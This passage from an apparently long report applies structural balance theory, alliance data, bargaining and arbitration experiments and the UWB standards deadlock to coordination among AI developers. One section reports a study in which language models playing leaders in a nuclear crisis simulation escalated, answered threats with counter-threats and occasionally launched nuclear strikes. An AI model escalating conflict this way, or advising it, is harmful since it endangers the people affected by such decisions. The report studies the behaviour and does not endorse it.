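| Cooperation, agreement on pace and the lawsuit together | Friendly | Friendly | Hostile | No |

The first two rows had to come out balanced. If ties record whether two companies agree on a single yes-or-no question, those that answer yes form one camp and those that answer no form the other. A researcher who coded only one issue would find perfect camps in any industry, however friendly its members were otherwise. Imbalance appears only when companies divide differently on different issues, which Wayman calls cross-cutting cleavages. Vaccario, Górski and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Structural balance in complex networks*,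 a long review of the field, that when members have several kinds of tie at once, the network's balance depends partly on how the researcher combines the ties.

Other researchers have coded real companies in much the same way, with research alliances as friendly ties and legal disputes as hostile ones. One study in the review covers biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms from 1996 to 2006. Collaboration and conflict each led to more of the same, so the industry separated into a collaborative part and a quarrelsome part. The firms seemed to avoid unbalanced triangles more than they sought out balanced ones. This pattern differs from a split into two hostile camps, and Vaccario and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested whether company networks outside finance are more balanced than expected by chance.

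### How a network settles

In *Dynamics of Social Balance on Networks*, Antal, Krapivsky and Redner simulated two rules for changing ties in groups where every member has a tie to every other.

Under the first rule, the computer picks a triangle at random and, if it's unbalanced, repairs it by flipping one tie. It does this without checking the other triangles that share the tie, so one repair can unbalance many of them. Antal, Krapivsky and Redner call this behavior "the social graces of the clueless" in *Social Balance on Networks*, a shorter account of the same work.

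If a triangle has three hostile ties, the rule makes one of them friendly. If it has one hostile tie, the rule makes that tie friendly with probability p, and otherwise turns one of the two friendly ties hostile. So p measures how strongly members lean toward reconciliation.

| Leaning toward reconciliation | Where the group ends up | How the time needed grows with group size N |
|---|---|---|
| p below 1/2 | Two hostile camps | Faster than exponentially, roughly as e^(N²) |
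| p equal to 1/2 | All friends (almost always, in a large group) | As N^(4/3) |
| p above 1/2 | All friends (almost always, in a large group) | As the logarithm of N |

When p is one third, each tie in a triangle with one hostile tie is equally likely to flip. The formulas then imply that in a large group, the share of friendly ties stays near half, as does the share of unbalanced triangles. The group would eventually form two camps, but this would take so long that in practice it would never happen.

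Under the second rule, members consider everyone they know before changing a relationship. The computer picks a tie and flips it if that reduces the total number of unbalanced triangles. If the total would stay the same, it flips the tie half the time, and if the total would rise, it leaves the tie unchanged. The time to reach a final state grows only with the logarithm of the group's size, so a group of 100 should take about twice as long as a group of 10.

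The second rule can also get stuck in what Antal and colleagues call a jammed state. Suppose nine members form three mutually hostile camps of three. A tie between members of two different camps belongs to seven triangles. The four whose third member comes from one of those two camps are balanced, and the three whose third member comes from the remaining camp are unbalanced. Flipping the tie would leave four unbalanced triangles instead of three, so the rule forbids it. The same is true of every other tie between camps, and flipping a tie inside a camp would unbalance even more triangles, so the three-way split is permanent.

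Jammed states can exist only in groups of nine or of eleven or more. For example, if six companies formed three hostile pairs, each tie between pairs would belong to two balanced and two unbalanced triangles, so it could flip. Large groups have many more jammed patterns than balanced ones, but the simulations rarely ended in a jammed one. The main exception was groups in which everyone started as enemies, though jamming became less common there as the groups got larger. If frontier AI developers behaved this way, there would probably be too few to get stuck in a three-way split, and they would end up united or in two camps.

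Which of the two happens depends on how friendly the group is at the start:

- Below about 40% friendly ties, large groups split into two camps of nearly equal size.
- Between about 40% and 65%, they still split, but one camp is larger, and the difference grows with the starting share of friendly ties.
- Above about 65% (two-thirds in the shorter account), the hostile ties disappear and everyone becomes friends.

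When about half of the ties are friendly, chance alone will leave some way to divide the group so that members are slightly friendlier within the two parts than between them. The rule amplifies this small difference until no hostile ties remain within the parts and no friendly ties remain between them. Antal and colleagues can't fully explain where the threshold lies, since their rough calculation puts it at 50%.

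Seven companies have 21 ties between them, so going from 60% to 70% friendly ties means changing about two. Settling two disputes early might therefore matter more than settling several after camps have formed. But the threshold comes from simulations of much larger groups and should be less sharp in a group of seven.

Vaccario and colleagues describe another model, in which a single actor can in principle steer the whole network into any balanced split just by choosing its own friends and enemies. That would give a lot of influence to a skilled moderator, but also to a troublemaker.

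None of these simulations includes money or lets two members ignore each other. They also treat every member as equally important, unlike Robert Axelrod's model of how companies choose sides. A more basic problem is that real ties may seldom switch between friendly and hostile. Traag and colleagues cite a study of an online game whose players almost never turned a friend into an enemy or the reverse. Groups of three mutual enemies were fairly common, while groups of three with exactly one hostile tie were much rarer. This pattern fits the weaker theory, which allows many camps, better than the two-camp theory. The rarity of switches also suggests that camps may form mainly through the new ties people choose to make.

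### Alliances and rivalries since 1816

States provide the longest record for testing whether networks become balanced. In *Structural balance of alliance and rivalry networks in international relations*, Oishi and Sakuwa (2020) built a network of states for every year from 1816 to 2009. Two states had a friendly tie if they shared an offensive or defensive alliance, and a hostile tie if each regarded the other as an enemy. If a pair had both, the tie counted as hostile.

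A network with mostly friendly ties will have many balanced triangles by chance. Oishi and Sakuwa therefore shuffled the friendly and hostile labels among the existing ties 1,000 times and compared the shuffled networks with the real one. The real network had significantly more balanced triangles from 1816 to 1866 and from 1942 to 2009. In the 75 years between, the difference was mostly too small to rule out chance.

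The middle period includes the alliances before 1914, which Antal and colleagues present as an especially compelling example of balance. Six great powers sorted themselves into two camps, but the wider network of states was hardly more balanced than expected by chance. A convincing example from six chosen countries may therefore be weak evidence about the whole system.

Oishi and Sakuwa also looked at how triangles changed from one year to the next. When a missing tie formed and completed a triangle of three states, the new triangle tended to be balanced, especially after the Second World War. Balanced triangles also tended to last in that period. But unbalanced triangles were hardly ever more likely to change than chance would predict. States seem to avoid forming unbalanced triangles but not to rush to change the ones they are already in. This is better for mediators than the theory implies,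 because a state already on good terms with two enemies may be able to stay that way.

Both turning points involve changes in who the members were or which camp they belonged to. German unification merged many small allied states into one, which removed a dense group of friendly ties. After the Second World War, the Western alliance absorbed West Germany, Italy and Japan, which had all been on the losing side. Oishi and Sakuwa think mergers may be an important factor that the theory leaves out. This seems even more likely for companies, which merge more often than countries do, and a takeover can end a two-camp division without anyone changing their mind.

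Traag and colleagues used different data, from the Correlates of War project. They counted alliances as friendly ties and military disputes as hostile ones, weighted both by seriousness, and estimated how much of the network would have to change to become balanced. That amount rose and fell without a lasting trend toward zero, including during and after the Cold War. In most years, though, dividing the world into two factions explained nearly as much as dividing it into many.

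The exception was 1944, when 411 of the network's 1,785 triangles were unbalanced, 406 of them with three hostile ties. Nine countries, including France, Germany, Italy and Russia, all had recorded conflicts with one another. Counting each pair of countries separately makes the war look much messier than the two-sided contest people remember.

Vaccario and colleagues compared many such studies and found fairly good evidence that states take their friends' friends and enemies into account, but weak evidence that the whole system moves toward two camps. They call balance "a lens rather than a law". It would be reasonable to use balance theory to guess which relationships between AI companies are fragile, but not to predict that the industry will split in two.

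### Two powers or many

Even if two camps form, they might be peaceful. Waltz's 1964 case for a world of two great powers relied on the Cold War, in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack. He also thought two powers are less likely to misjudge each other than several are, because each can watch its one rival closely instead of dividing its attention.

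Waltz (2000) later added that uncertainty about who is stronger increases with the number of powers, and that a coalition's strength and unity are hard to estimate. The second point is another reason not to apply his theory to blocs of AI developers, since each bloc would have to guess both for the other.

Deutsch and Singer (1964) argued, in contrast, that wars should become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two powers toward many. They called a system stable if it was likely to keep its essential features, which meant that no nation dominated, most members survived and no large war broke out.

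One of their arguments is based on the number of possible relationships, which grows much faster than the number of actors because N independent actors form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. More relationships make cross-cutting cleavages more likely. Their other argument is that an actor dividing its attention equally among its rivals gives each a share of 1/(N − 1).

| Independent actors | Pairs | Attention each actor can give to each rival |
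|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 33% |
| 6 | 15 | 20% |
| 8 | 28 | 14% |

Deutsch and Singer supposed that an actor must devote some minimum share of its attention to a rival before the two drift into an arms race or a war. If the minimum were 25%, for example, and each actor divided its attention equally among the others, four actors could still have serious conflicts but six could not. Equal division is unrealistic, because a company will watch its closest competitor and mostly ignore the rest. If six companies form two disciplined blocs, they behave like two actors, and every dispute becomes part of the single relationship between the blocs.

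Waltz agrees with Deutsch and Singer that the more actors there are, the less attention each one gets. But Deutsch and Singer think close attention can feed an arms race in which each side reacts to everything the other does, while Waltz thinks it can prevent mistakes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI firms, restraint lasts only if each firm notices quickly when the other speeds up, which supports Waltz. With many rivals to watch, a firm might take longer to notice that one of them was cheating. Outside monitors could weaken this argument by telling each firm what its rivals were doing.

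Deutsch and Singer thought that systems of many powers would also destroy themselves eventually, though more slowly than tight two-bloc systems. They hoped the extra time would let people find a more dependable basis for order. Richard Rosecrance, another political scientist, expected a world of many powers to have fewer arms races than a two-bloc world but more conflicts overall, with less predictable results. He urged a mixture of the two.

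### Blocs with and without a middle

Morton Kaplan's *System and Process in International Politics* (1957), which Wayman credits with popularizing this kind of classification, distinguishes between loose and tight bipolar systems. In a loose system, two blocs coexist with states that belong to neither and with a universal organization such as the United Nations. These outsiders mediate between the blocs and have an interest in preventing war between them. In a tight system, the outsiders have joined a bloc or no longer matter, so nobody is left to mediate, and Kaplan expected high tension and instability.

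Wayman explains the calming effect of outsiders by treating hostility as distance. If two camps stand at opposite ends of a line, a neutral outsider in the middle is only half as far from each camp as they are from each other. It can have fairly calm relations with everyone, and many such neutrals make the whole system's politics more moderate.

Structural balance theory predicts that the same neutrals will find it hard to avoid taking sides, because a triangle is unbalanced when one member is on good terms with two others who are enemies. If Kaplan and the balance theorists are both right, a loose two-bloc system will tend to become a tight one unless something keeps the neutrals neutral.

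The evidence on whether the middle disappears is mixed. Vaccario and colleagues cite work in which triangles with one hostile tie were the least stable, but they also report that unbalanced triangles among states show little systematic tendency to break up or become balanced. Traag and colleagues find non-aligned states grouped outside the two main camps at the height of the Cold War, so a middle can last a long time even in a very hostile system. Earlier, Doreian and Mrvar found that a pattern with two hostile camps and a mediating third group fit several real networks better than the standard pattern of mutually hostile camps. This is only modest support for mediators, since a more flexible pattern will usually fit better whether or not it's true.

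The non-aligned states had their own territory and governments, and most could get by without joining either side. An evaluator that depends on AI companies for access and funding is in a weaker position. If one bloc withdrew that support because the evaluator worked with the other, the evaluator might have to choose a side.

### Why the two kinds of bipolarity give different answers

Wayman thinks Waltz was partly talking about something different from Deutsch and Singer. Waltz's argument depends mostly on polarity, while Deutsch and Singer's argument about cross-cutting relationships depends on polarisation.

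The two are easy to confuse because some measures combine them. Wayman starts from a measure that Michael Wallace used in 1973, which treats each state as a weight at some distance from the center of a space. Suppose six equally strong companies stand on a line, with two at the center and two at each end, a distance of 1 from the center. The average squared distance, weighted by strength, is 0.67. If the four companies at the ends double in strength, the average rises to 0.80, though no company has moved. An index like this can't show whether the camps have moved apart or their members have become stronger.

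Wayman measures power and clustering separately, which gives four kinds of system. He finds that Europe went through all four within about fifty years.

| Europe | Power | Clustering | What Wayman's theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the First World War, before Hitler | Several major powers | No tight camps | War less likely, but large if it comes |
| The Second World War | Several major powers | Two camps | War likely and large |
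| Early 1950s | Two dominant powers | Two camps | War likely, but limited |
| Early 1970s | Two dominant powers | Loosening camps | War less likely and limited |

Wayman's test, which used data from the Correlates of War project, gave more consistent results for power than for clustering. When power was concentrated in two states, the wars that did break out were smaller, in both the nineteenth and the twentieth centuries. The two kinds of bipolarity were almost uncorrelated, so a study of one couldn't substitute for a study of the other. He believes this casts doubt on much of the earlier statistical work on the debate, and he criticizes studies by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and others.

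If the theory carried over to AI, the American developers would risk ending up in the worst row. Several of them have similar capabilities, and none can dictate to the others. If they formed two rigid camps, restraint would be more likely to break down, and a breakdown would be more likely to involve everyone, since each camp would feel unable to abandon a reckless member. The situation between the United States and China is closer to that of the early 1950s, when two dominant powers led two camps. In that case, the theory predicts frequent trouble between the two powers, but with some hope that they could contain it.

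That hope rests heavily on one case. The only modern period with two dominant powers was also the nuclear age, so the data can't show whether wars stayed small because there were two powers or because there were nuclear weapons. Wayman warns that a direct conflict between the superpowers could still have become a nuclear war.

### Stable camps can still fight

More recent research gives further reasons not to assume that a lasting division into two blocs will bring lasting restraint. Vaccario and colleagues describe work by Alvin Saperstein, who argued that governments can provoke wars by mechanically applying the rule "the enemy of my enemy is my friend", because this builds coalitions against a common target. Each new alliance makes the network more consistent, but it also makes the target more afraid.

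In a model by Jackson and Nei, no network of alliances is both stable and free of war unless trade makes it costly to attack a partner. Some AI developers sell computing power to competitors in the opposing bloc. If the model's logic applies to companies, a bloc that stopped buying from its opponents might weaken one of the few reasons both sides had to hold back.

In a model by Morrison and colleagues, camps are easier to form than to undo. As states put more weight on their friends' friendships and feuds, the system can jump from peace to general war. To return to peace, states have to reduce this weight well below the level at which war began. Between these two levels, either peace or war can persist, depending on which came first. Vaccario and colleagues caution that such sudden transitions are an analogy from physics, and that nobody has measured one among real states.

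Balance can also help or hinder a group's ability to make decisions. In one experiment, balanced groups of three solved problems better than unbalanced ones, perhaps because they had less tension. On Wikipedia, however, articles tended to be worse when their editors sorted themselves more consistently into friends and enemies. The editors seemed to judge a contribution by who had written it. Two blocs in an AI standards body could have the same problem if each opposed sensible tests because the other had proposed them.

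### Few systems and many coding choices

All of this research relies on very few cases. Oishi and Sakuwa have 194 yearly networks, but each is nearly the same as the one before, and their main finding is a contrast among only three periods. Wayman's results on clustering differ between the two centuries studied, and there is no comparable data from a third century to help decide between them.

The results also depend on what counts as a tie. Hostile ties can be defined by military disputes or by long rivalries. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals throughout the Cold War but mostly avoided direct clashes, so a network of disputes would often miss the most important hostile relationship of the period. Most pairs of states have neither an alliance nor a conflict, and Vaccario and colleagues warn that leaving out these neutral pairs can discard an important part of the network.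 Leaving them out would also make any middle ground look smaller than it is.

Formal alliances can also give a wrong picture of which bloc a country belongs to. Traag and colleagues' method put much of the Arab world in the Western camp in 1962 because Morocco and Libya had alliances with France. It put Yugoslavia there too, because of its alliances with Greece and Turkey, although historians usually call it non-aligned. A researcher who sorted AI companies into blocs by whether they signed the White House accord would make a similar mistake, since Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all signed it.

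Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Two tight camps may make war more likely, but states that expect a war have good reason to seek allies, and a war already under way forces others to choose sides. Wayman's clearest example of several powers in two camps is the Second World War, when the powers had divided largely because of the fighting. He suggests that hostility's effect on alliances may also explain why his nineteenth-century results differed.

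## Experiments and crisis exercises

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a single rule, which the record of alliances could not. Most of the players are students dividing small sums of money, so a difference in results between two rules is more reliable than any single percentage.

### Does requiring everyone's consent cause delay?

In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg had 48 Oxford students work in groups of three, each dividing £20. Each member proposed a division, everyone voted on all three proposals, and the computer picked which proposal's vote would count. If that proposal failed, the sum shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Half the students needed two votes out of three to pass a proposal, and the other half needed all three. They played 15 times with changing partners.

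Under majority rule, 87% of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70% under unanimity. Part of the gap arises because unanimity requires a third person to agree, but students also refused similar offers more often under unanimity. A student who refused an offer could expect about 30% of the current sum from the next round. Students refused 64% of offers of about that size under unanimity, compared with 48% under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg think this is because refusing is riskier under majority rule, where the next proposer can exclude a player who refused.

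The drawback of majority rule is that it can leave one player with nothing. In the last ten games, more than three-quarters of the majority-rule proposals did this, while almost every proposal under unanimity gave each player at least 30%. The players were students who had to accept the result, but an AI developer that got nothing could leave a voluntary body.

In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) repeated the experiment with 101 students, some in groups of seven, and made delay more expensive.

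| Group size and cost of a failed round | Passed under majority rule | Passed under unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 players, 10% of the sum (first experiment) | 87% | 70% |
| 3 players, half the sum | 88% | 74% |
| 7 players, half the sum | 75% | 67% |

Unanimity did no more harm in larger groups than in smaller ones, contrary to what the researchers had expected. This experiment's evidence that unanimity causes delay is also weaker once the analysis allows for students in the same session influencing each other.

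These delays are small. If later rounds in the first experiment had gone like the first round, groups would have lost about 4% of the money under unanimity and 1.5% under majority rule. But a group that never agreed got nothing, so nobody in these games liked the default outcome. Deadlock could last much longer if one bloc preferred the default.

*Legislative bargaining with costly communication* describes a game that comes closer to negotiating during a dangerous race. Players could talk before anyone made a proposal, but each second of talk raised the chance that the game would end without a deal, leaving everyone with a fixed payment. Groups in the experiment still talked longer when they needed unanimity.

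### Does a shared catastrophe produce restraint?

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether people will pay to avoid a disaster that would hurt them all. Their 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten and didn't know the game was about the climate. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged to buy a number of chips, but neither was binding.

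When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the catastrophe. All ten avoided it when they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. The two groups that failed each did so because one player bought far fewer chips than promised.

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200. Catastrophe was certain for 16 of the 20 groups that faced this uncertainty and at least 80% likely for the other four. A spin of a wheel decided the outcome for those four, and catastrophe occurred in all of them.

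The payoffs explain why. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Each player also receives the usual €0.05 per chip, for a total of €0.20. The chip is therefore worth €2 to the ten players together but only €0.20 to the person who pays €1 for it, so the group is in a Prisoner's Dilemma. When the threshold is known to be 150, a player who expects the others to buy exactly 135 chips knows that buying 14 instead of 15 would cost everyone €15.

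Barrett and Dannenberg then tried narrower ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. The success rates in the next table come from *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), and the chip values follow from the game's payoffs.

| Where the threshold could lie | Value of one more chip in that range to its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
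|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Groups had some success only where an expensive chip was worth more to its buyer than the €1 it cost.

This makes restraint among AI developers harder to sustain, since nobody knows at what capability an AI system becomes catastrophically dangerous. Developers also disagree about the range and the odds, which the students agreed on. Uncertainty about how bad a disaster would be may matter less, as long as everyone expects it to be bad enough.

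Splitting into two blocs might help, however. If the ten students had formed two disciplined teams of five, each team would have counted the benefit to all its members. In the widest range, an extra chip would then have been worth 5 × €0.20, or €1, to the team, which is what it cost. Having fewer decision-makers reduces free riding, but only if each bloc can make its members contribute their share.

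When the students knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when only the threshold was uncertain, 82% bought fewer. On average, those groups with the uncertain threshold proposed buying 166 chips, pledged about 158 and bought 77. A voluntary pledge to pace AI development may therefore be weak evidence of what a developer will do unless the developer also believes that breaking it would be dangerous or against its interests.

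### Warnings that arrive late

Developers might learn more about the threshold as they approach it. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could give $0, $2 or $4 to a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund was below the threshold after the last round, everyone lost 90% of their remaining money.

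Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

| What the group knew | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| Range narrowed to $84–$156 halfway | 38% |
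| Range narrowed to $108–$132 halfway | 61% |

The narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the second half. The experiment had only ten groups in each condition, too few to tell whether the warning also reduced the chance of catastrophe. Hurlstone and colleagues think a larger experiment would probably have shown that it did.

For AI, this suggests that evaluators could encourage restraint by locating dangerous capabilities precisely, but that slightly better estimates might change nothing. In the laboratory, every player also believed the warning and received it with half the game left. But a rival bloc might dismiss an evaluator's warning as self-serving, and the warning might come only after the dangerous model exists.

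Communication can help when players start from unequal positions. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and others, with a known threshold, in which the computer made three players give the maximum for three rounds while three others gave nothing. Without communication, the three who had given nothing were richer and went on giving much less. When players could exchange non-binding pledges, the richer ones signaled that they would make up the difference, and groups avoided catastrophe much more often. A leading AI developer might similarly win over a follower by offering to bear more of the burden of pacing, though the experiment doesn't show that this would work with an uncertain threshold.

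Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the payoffs instead of relying on fear of the threshold. They suggest, among other things, restricting trade with countries that stay out of an agreement. Chip suppliers or large customers could similarly refuse to deal with an AI developer that stays out.

### Mediators with and without power

In theory, a mediator can make peace more likely even if it cannot enforce anything and knows less than the two sides. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested this with pairs of players who had to share a resource. Each player privately knew their own strength, which determined what they would get in a conflict. Before bargaining, players sent messages about their strength either to each other or to a mediator, who then recommended a division.

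In an experiment by Casella and colleagues, players told a mediator the truth more often than they told each other, but peace was about as frequent when they communicated directly. This is a reason to doubt that embedded evaluators would restrain AI developers merely by carrying honest information between them. However, evaluators would inspect a company's models directly, whereas the mediator had to rely on what the players claimed.

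Mediators who can punish do better. In an experiment reported in *Mediation and Conflict Prevention* (Eisenkopf and Bächtiger, 2013), a mediator who also acted as an enforcer, by credibly threatening to punish uncooperative players, achieved the efficient outcome in most cases.

The enforcer may not have to be neutral. *Mediation and Conflict Management* (Eisenkopf, 2009) reports similar results when the mediator favored one side or had no stake in preventing a conflict. This is encouraging for the US government as a moderator among American companies, since it could punish them but has taken sides. But the result depends on the mediator recommending cooperation, which a government opposed to pacing might not do.

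Mediators who could only talk also increased cooperation in Eisenkopf's experiment, but when cooperation failed, the losing side did particularly badly. A developer that slowed down on a mediator's advice while its rival raced would be in the same position.

### When an arbitrator makes people stubborn

An arbitrator guarantees a decision, which may give both sides less reason to reach one themselves. Negotiators who expect the arbitrator to split the difference can gain by making extreme demands. One proposed remedy is final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's last offer.

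Kritikos (2005), in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, compared both systems with bargaining alone. He had 300 students bargain in pairs over 259 units of money, worth about €13, and recruited 20 graduate students as arbitrators. From the third offer onward, each new offer cost the pair 10 units. A pair that broke off talks got nothing if there was no arbitrator, but lost only another 10 units if there was one.

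| | No arbitrator | Arbitrator free to choose | Arbitrator must pick a final offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to agree | 8% | 34% | 14% |
| Median first demand, out of 259 units | 165 | 190 | 170 |

Arbitration probably caused some of the increase in disputes by making disagreement cheaper. But the two kinds of arbitration cost the same, so cost can't explain the gap between 34% and 14%. The arbitrators' decisions explain it better. In 11 of the 12 disputes between an extreme and a moderate bargainer, arbitrators who were free to choose gave the extreme bargainer more than half, about 151 units on average before costs. Arbitrators who had to pick one of the final offers chose the more equal one in all seven disputes.

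Farber, Currie and colleagues (1992) found that final-offer arbitration led to at least as many disputes as conventional arbitration. In their experiment, a computer drew the awards at random, so players couldn't influence the result with their demands. Kritikos argues that this design removed the effect that final-offer arbitration is supposed to prevent. His own comparison is small, with 50 pairs per system, each bargaining once after a practice game.

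AI developers will face each other repeatedly, which might teach them to settle. Bolton and Katok (1998), in *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*, kept 50 pairs of Penn State students together for 12 rounds. In each round, the two players stated how they would divide 100 chips, then either accepted the other's offer or held firm. If both held firm, players in half the pairs got nothing, while players in the other half each got an arbitrator's award averaging 45 chips.

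The dispute rate fell from 18% in the first six rounds to 7% in the last six without an arbitrator, and from 37% to 22% with one. Players learned mainly from failure. Each dispute brought their next offers about nine chips closer without an arbitrator, but only about two chips closer with one.

Pairs still lost less money with an arbitrator. Without one, a dispute destroyed the whole sum, so pairs lost about 12% of their money over the 12 rounds. Pairs with an arbitrator had more than twice as many disputes but lost only about 3%. If failing to agree means a dangerous race, two blocs may be better off with an arbitrator, even if they use it too often.

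There is less evidence that using an arbitrator once makes people more likely to use one again. *Is Arbitration Addictive?* reports no such effect in a laboratory experiment and only weak signs of one among teachers in British Columbia. This is compatible with Bolton and Katok's result, because players can come to rely less on an arbitrator over time and still learn more slowly than they would without one.

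Laboratory results on arbitration have the best support from outside the laboratory. Bolton and Katok cite field studies in which unions and employers reached fewer agreements on their own when arbitration was available. They also cite a review by Alvin Roth, who found similar dispute rates in experiments and in real negotiations. So small stakes don't seem to be the only reason students fail to agree in experiments.

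A government that promised to choose between two blocs' AI rulebooks should therefore expect more extreme proposals unless it also promised to pick one of them unchanged. Even that promise might not moderate the proposals. Kritikos's arbitrators could use an equal split as an obvious standard of fairness, but there is no equally obvious midpoint between two blocs that disagree about the danger, and each might think its own final offer was the moderate one.

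### Simulated AI races

Crisis exercises can include details that a bargaining game leaves out, such as new technology and rivalry between governments. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) is about Intelligence Rising, a strategy game first developed in 2018 for exploring possible AI futures. An expert in eliciting judgments questioned the game's three senior facilitators to find out what decision-makers could learn from it.

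Facilitators see more games than any participant and can notice recurring moves, but the memories of three people can't establish how often restraint would fail or what difference a mediator would make. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* gives the game a second purpose, raising awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Participants who spend a day thinking about such risks may be more cautious than executives with investors and release dates, or more reckless because losing a game has no real consequences for them.

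### Language models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) replaced the human players with three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash), which played opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflict accelerated when both sides' threats were highly credible. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen.

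This is almost the opposite of what deterrence is supposed to achieve, and it would be alarming if AI companies or governments behaved the same way. But the experiment is evidence about language models. Their training text includes a great deal of Cold War strategy and fiction about nuclear war, and they may reproduce the drama in it. A model has no employees who can resign, no customers and no country to lose. A company deciding whether to delay a product also has months to think and many options that a leader in a nuclear crisis lacks.

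*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to arms control and non-proliferation, which are closer to the problem of agreeing on limits for AI. It cites earlier work by Lamparth and colleagues on how human experts and language models behave differently in war games. Those differences are another reason not to treat models as substitutes for people.

The models' behavior would matter more directly if the blocs used them as advisers. If both blocs consulted models that behaved like those in *AI Arms and Influence*, the models might advise each bloc to answer a threat with a bigger one.

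## Industry cases: rival camps of technology firms

Most players in the bargaining experiments were strangers dividing small sums. Technology companies have fought similar two-sided contests with years of engineering work at stake, usually over which of two incompatible designs would become an industry standard. Some of these contests took place in committees that published their minutes, which record who blocked which proposals.

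### Ultrawideband radio

Ultrawideband sends data over a few meters by spreading a very weak signal across a wide range of frequencies. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorized it in 2002. That December, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) approved a project to write a standard for fast links between home devices and named the committee 802.15.3a.

The IEEE committee on ultra-wideband (UWB) began with 23 proposals and reduced them to two, according to eurotechnews' *IEEE gives up on UWB standard* (2006). Some of the reduction came from mergers. Shortly before the first vote, Texas Instruments joined a coalition that included Intel, and Internet News' *TI, Intel and CE Companies Form UWB Juggernaut* described the industry as essentially divided into two groups from then on. Intel's camp, later the WiMedia Alliance, wanted a signal that hopped between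 bands. Motorola and XtremeSpectrum, a start-up that Motorola bought, wanted very short pulses spread over one much wider band. This second camp became the UWB Forum, led by Freescale, Motorola's former chip business. IEEE Spectrum reported that the two sides disagreed mainly about interference with other radios, power use and the cost of chips.

Members first voted to eliminate one of the two proposals, then voted on whether to confirm the other, which needed 75% approval. If confirmation failed, opponents explained what would change their minds, and the eliminated proposal could return in a later round. The following counts come from Miller's *Albuquerque Meeting Minutes* (2003) and Gerald Wineinger's *Orlando Meeting Minutes* (2004), *Portland, OR Meeting Minutes* (2004) and *Monterey Meeting Minutes* (2005). The last column is calculated from these counts.

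| Confirmation vote | Whose proposal | For | Against | Share in favor | Opponents who would have had to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2003 | WiMedia camp | 96 | 69 | 58% | 28 |
| March 2004 | WiMedia camp | 85 | 50 | 63% | 17 |
| July 2004 | UWB Forum camp | 72 | 76 | 49% | 39 |
| January 2005 | UWB Forum camp | 82 | 70 | 54% | 32 |

The WiMedia camp would have won in November 2003 under a simple-majority rule, but the other camp could still have sold its own chips because IEEE standards are voluntary.

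The lead changed hands in July 2004 on a vote of 74 to 73, though the same companies still led each camp. According to CommLawBlog (2010), a law firm's blog, individuals vote in these committees, and both sides tried to pack the meetings, which the rules allowed. Members also voted in blocs. In March 2004, several opponents of the WiMedia proposal submitted nearly identical paragraphs as their personal reasons.

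The committee's chair, Bob Heile, later made the ballots anonymous, citing bloc voting among other problems. Support for the UWB Forum's proposal rose only from 49% to 54%, and a change in who attended could explain even that. If many engineers had been voting against their own judgment to please their employers, secret ballots should have changed more votes.

### Who could have broken the deadlock

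Heile could mediate but not decide, and his control over procedure was limited. In July 2004, a member wanted to bring the decisive vote forward by two days. Heile ruled the request out of order, but the committee voted 65 to 59 to overturn his ruling. The decisive vote kept its original date only because he then said that the change would need 75% support and that no room was available.

After both proposals failed, Heile, the chair, said people from both sides had approached him about ending the deadlock. He held a non-binding vote on keeping both designs in the standard, and it passed 72 to 69. An engineer behind the WiMedia proposal asked for the minutes to record that he hadn't approached Heile.

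The FCC had more influence than Heile because many opponents of the WiMedia proposal said they doubted that its hopping signal complied with FCC rules. Several offered to change their votes if the FCC approved the signal in writing. In July 2004, the FCC told Heile that it was still investigating. The next year it granted the WiMedia camp a waiver, but worded it to let both designs transmit at four times the power. This dealt with much of the legal objection, but the deadlock continued. Either the legal objection had never been the main one, or other disagreements had become more important while the committee waited.

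A neutral technical assessment might have changed at least one vote. Michael Dydyk, an engineer who voted no in November 2003, promised to support whichever proposal an official joint team recommended. Some members had already tried to agree on a document setting out how to compare the two designs fairly, but they hadn't finished it. AI evaluators could run into the same problem, since test results can't settle a dispute between blocs that disagree about what to test.

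### A compromise that one side refused

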